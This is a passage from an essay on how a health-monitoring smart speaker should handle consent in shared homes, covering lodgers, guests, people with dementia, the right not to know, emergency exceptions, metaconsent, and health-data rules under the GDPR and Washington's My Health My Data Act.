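- The lodger may worry about losing the room and agree to avoid an argument. If the couple asks, the lodger is under more pressure than if the app sends a private question and never reveals who said no.
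- Parents can decide for a young child, but an older child should have a say. A teenager may have good reasons not to want a parent to receive an alert about crying at night.
- Guests may stay for an hour and never see the app. Asking each of them for consent is unrealistic, so the speaker should not look for signs of illness in guests at all, except perhaps in an emergency.

Guests should at least be able to tell that the device is listening. *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies* recommends that devices alert people to monitoring, perhaps with a noise or a light like the coloured ring on an Alexa speaker. This works well for a device that listens occasionally, but on one that monitors all night, the light would always be on and people would soon stop noticing it. The maker could use a different colour when a health feature is running, but the buyer would still have to explain to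 guests what it meant.

### When nobody knows whose finding it is

Suppose the smart speaker detects a persistent cough from the hallway but cannot tell who is coughing. Messaging only the buyer might disclose the lodger's illness, and messaging everyone would certainly disclose one person's illness to the rest of the household.

The company could try to fix this by training the speaker to recognise each person's voice. To respect the lodger's refusal, the company would then have to store a voice profile of the person who wanted the least monitoring.

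A simpler rule applies a refusal to the room instead of the person. If anyone who regularly sleeps in a room says no, sleep detection stays off there. The smart speaker discards any finding it can't match to a person, unless someone may be in immediate danger. In that case, it can ask the whole room whether anyone needs help without first identifying who made the sound.

This rule lets one partner block a feature that might help the other. But the partner who wants the feature can often use something that monitors only them, such as a home sleep test, while the partner who objects to a bedroom microphone can avoid it only by sleeping elsewhere.

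### People who are developing dementia

Cognitive decline can take away a person's ability to consent to a smart speaker checking them for signs of it. Someone in the early stages may understand the device when they switch it on but not a year later.

*A Blockchain-Based Consent Platform for Active Assisted Living* describes one proposal, rolling consent, in which whoever collects the data repeatedly explains it and assesses whether the person can still decide. This would work in a research study with regular visits. A smart speaker should not do it alone, because assessing a person's mental capacity by voice is itself a test for cognitive decline, which the person may not have agreed to.

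People can also state their wishes in advance, including whom the company may tell. But their later behaviour may not match those wishes. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, a study of professionals' views, says that both earlier wishes and current ones, inferred from behaviour, need respect. It also warns that if such technology is sold directly to consumers, consent might become no more than accepting the terms of service.

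*Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes a person with dementia who kept unplugging their voice assistant. The carer explained that the person did not recognise the device or thought it was a fire risk. The paper points out that unplugging it could also have been the person's way of saying they wanted to stop using it. The device did not stay in the home.

When a person unplugs a speaker, the company will usually see only a lost connection. If a speaker with a health feature repeatedly goes offline, the app could ask the carer whether the person is objecting, instead of just explaining how to reconnect it. It's safer to treat repeated unplugging as a refusal, since wrongly turning off a music speaker does little harm. The decision is harder if the device is also the person's only way to call for help.

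A relative may eventually have to decide for the patient. In one case in the same paper, a mother's dementia was too advanced for her to consent to research, so her son agreed as her consultee, the person responsible for judging what is in her best interests. A relative who buys a speaker has no such formal role and may mainly want reassurance. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* raises the questions of whether patients know enough about the monitoring in their homes and whether they can refuse it or turn it off. A relative should be reluctant to agree on the patient's behalf unless the answer to both is yes.

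### The wish not to know

Some people do not want to learn about an illness, particularly an untreatable one. The commission recognised a right not to know selected information, and gave the example of a frail, elderly patient in remission from cancer who might not want to hear about a new mass on a scan. It told clinicians to respect such a preference as far as their duty to the patient allows.

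Many people want to be told about medical findings. Schaefer and Savulescu cite a 2006 survey of 105 people who had taken part in brain imaging, in which 97 percent wanted to hear about incurable cancers and 91 percent about even benign abnormalities. The marathon runner said she would have been "blissfully ignorant" without her diagnosis, but she did not wish that her doctors had kept it from her. These people had volunteered for scans or been through a medical emergency, so they may not be typical of people who buy a speaker for music.

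Schaefer and Savulescu argue that anyone who accepts a right not to know should also accept a right to know, because the usual reasons for one (people's interests, privacy and autonomy) also support the other. They think researchers should disclose any finding that serves the participant's medical interests, and any other finding the participant is likely to understand. In their view, researchers should normally withhold the finding that a risk has doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent if it would make people believe they will probably become ill, unless the finding is medically useful.

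This argument makes the company's understandable silence about snoring harder to justify. But it applies to researchers, who owe participants something in return for their help, and to information they hold. A company that deletes its snoring labels has nothing to withhold, but if it keeps them, the people they describe have a good claim to see them.

In a shared bedroom, telling one person what they want to know can reveal it to another who does not want to know. A partner who reads a report on their own breathing may learn about the other's, and everyone within earshot hears a spoken alert. Private messages help, but couples talk to each other, so even if the company promises not to tell someone about a finding, it cannot guarantee that they will never learn of it.

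### Emergencies and refusal

A person who turns off health messages has probably not thought about choking. The commission thought that a consumer company's disclosure of significant, actionable findings might fall under everyone's duty of easy rescue. A smart speaker that detects a likely emergency should therefore ask whether anyone needs help, even if health messages are off.

The company should tell people about the exception for emergencies when they choose their settings. Burying it in the terms would make "off" misleading. The screen could read, "We won't tell you about signs of illness. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, the speaker will still ask if they need help."

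Some people, such as a dying person who has decided against resuscitation, may want to refuse even emergency detection. The commission allowed researchers to exclude people who opt out of lifesaving findings, or to accept them after explaining what opting out could mean for their health. A speaker company could offer a separate setting for emergencies. But turning it off would affect everyone in the room, so one person in a shared bedroom should not be able to turn it off alone.

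### Choosing how to be asked

People cannot give specific consent to receive an unforeseeable finding, because nobody can describe it in advance, but they can say how they would like to be asked. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed this for research data and called it metaconsent. For each type of research, people choose whether to give detailed consent every time, give broad consent, allow everything or refuse everything.

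Schaefer and Savulescu use the term for something different. Researchers who cannot afford counselling would warn participants that they might misunderstand a finding, and participants could choose to receive it anyway. They acknowledge the obvious objection that if people can do without an explanation of a finding, they might also do without an explanation of a study's risks. They answer that a finding is information about a person's body, whereas a study does something to it.

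Ploug and Holm's version is more useful for a smart speaker. When a software update adds a new kind of detection, one person might want to be asked each time, another might accept anything about sleep, and a third might refuse all health features permanently. Following these preferences would reduce the number of questions without treating silence as agreement.

The version of consent that waives explanation is riskier in a home than in research. A research participant who accepts a confusing result usually bears the consequences, but an unexplained alert about "abnormal breathing" may frighten the whole household. Neither version of consent lets one person choose for another. Blanket consent should expire after about a year, because people forget what they agreed to.

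### Health data in European and Washington law

Unlike the commission's advice, data-protection law is binding. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data concerning health unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent for specified purposes, but Seymour and colleagues (2023) say that the spoken consent Alexa collects may not meet this standard.

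In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies if processing can reveal protected information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta linking Facebook accounts to data about users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which concerned sensitive subjects. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

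This differs greatly from the commission's scheme, where the aim decides whether a finding is incidental or sought. Under the court's reasoning, the speaker's maker could not avoid Article 9 by proving that it only wanted cleaner audio. A false detection of apnoea could also count as health data, and so could a correct detection of apnoea in the lodger.

The law is less clear about how much a recording has to reveal. The court left it to the German court to decide whether Meta's data disclosed protected information. A nightly apnoea estimate almost certainly qualifies as health data, but a "snoring" label that the software deletes within seconds might not. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices state that footage of a person using a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, but that Article 9 applies if someone processes the footage to deduce sensitive information.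 The guidelines are older than the judgment and carry less authority, so a cautious company would not rely on them to treat bedroom recordings as ordinary data.

A company's purpose still matters under Article 5 of the GDPR, which bars it from collecting data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. This makes it hard to justify searching old music requests for signs of illness. Article 9 also has an exception for protecting the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That exception fits an unconscious person well, but not a conscious person who has said no.

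In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems, which would give some weight to whether a company wanted the data. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council. As proposed, the exception might help a company whose general model was accidentally trained on recordings of coughing, but not one whose speaker was designed to tell people what the coughing meant.

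Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, defines consumer health data to include bodily functions, vital signs and symptoms. The definition also covers information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, and uses to associate a person with a health condition. In guidance on the act, the state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that scores customers on how likely they are to be pregnant, based on their toiletry purchases. The score is health data, even though the purchase records ordinarily are not.

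Under the act, inferring health data counts as collecting it. A company needs opt-in consent for a specified purpose, unless the collection is necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and sharing the data requires separate consent. The act protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, whether or not they bought the product.

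| | Commission's scheme | EU law after the Meta judgment | Washington's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company's aim matter? | Yes, it separates incidental from sought findings | Not in deciding whether Article 9 applies | Partly, because an inference from non-health data counts when the company uses it to link a person with a health condition |
| Whose agreement counts? | Mainly that of the person who has or buys the test | That of the person the data concern | That of the person the data concern |
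| Is a notice enough? | Often, for incidental findings | No, unless an exception other than consent applies | No, unless the person requested a service that needs the data |

If one partner in Washington turns on a sleep feature, the company can probably process that partner's breathing data without further consent, because the partner requested the service. The company would need opt-in consent from the other partner, who did not request it, before estimating how often that person stops breathing, even if both sleep beside the same speaker.
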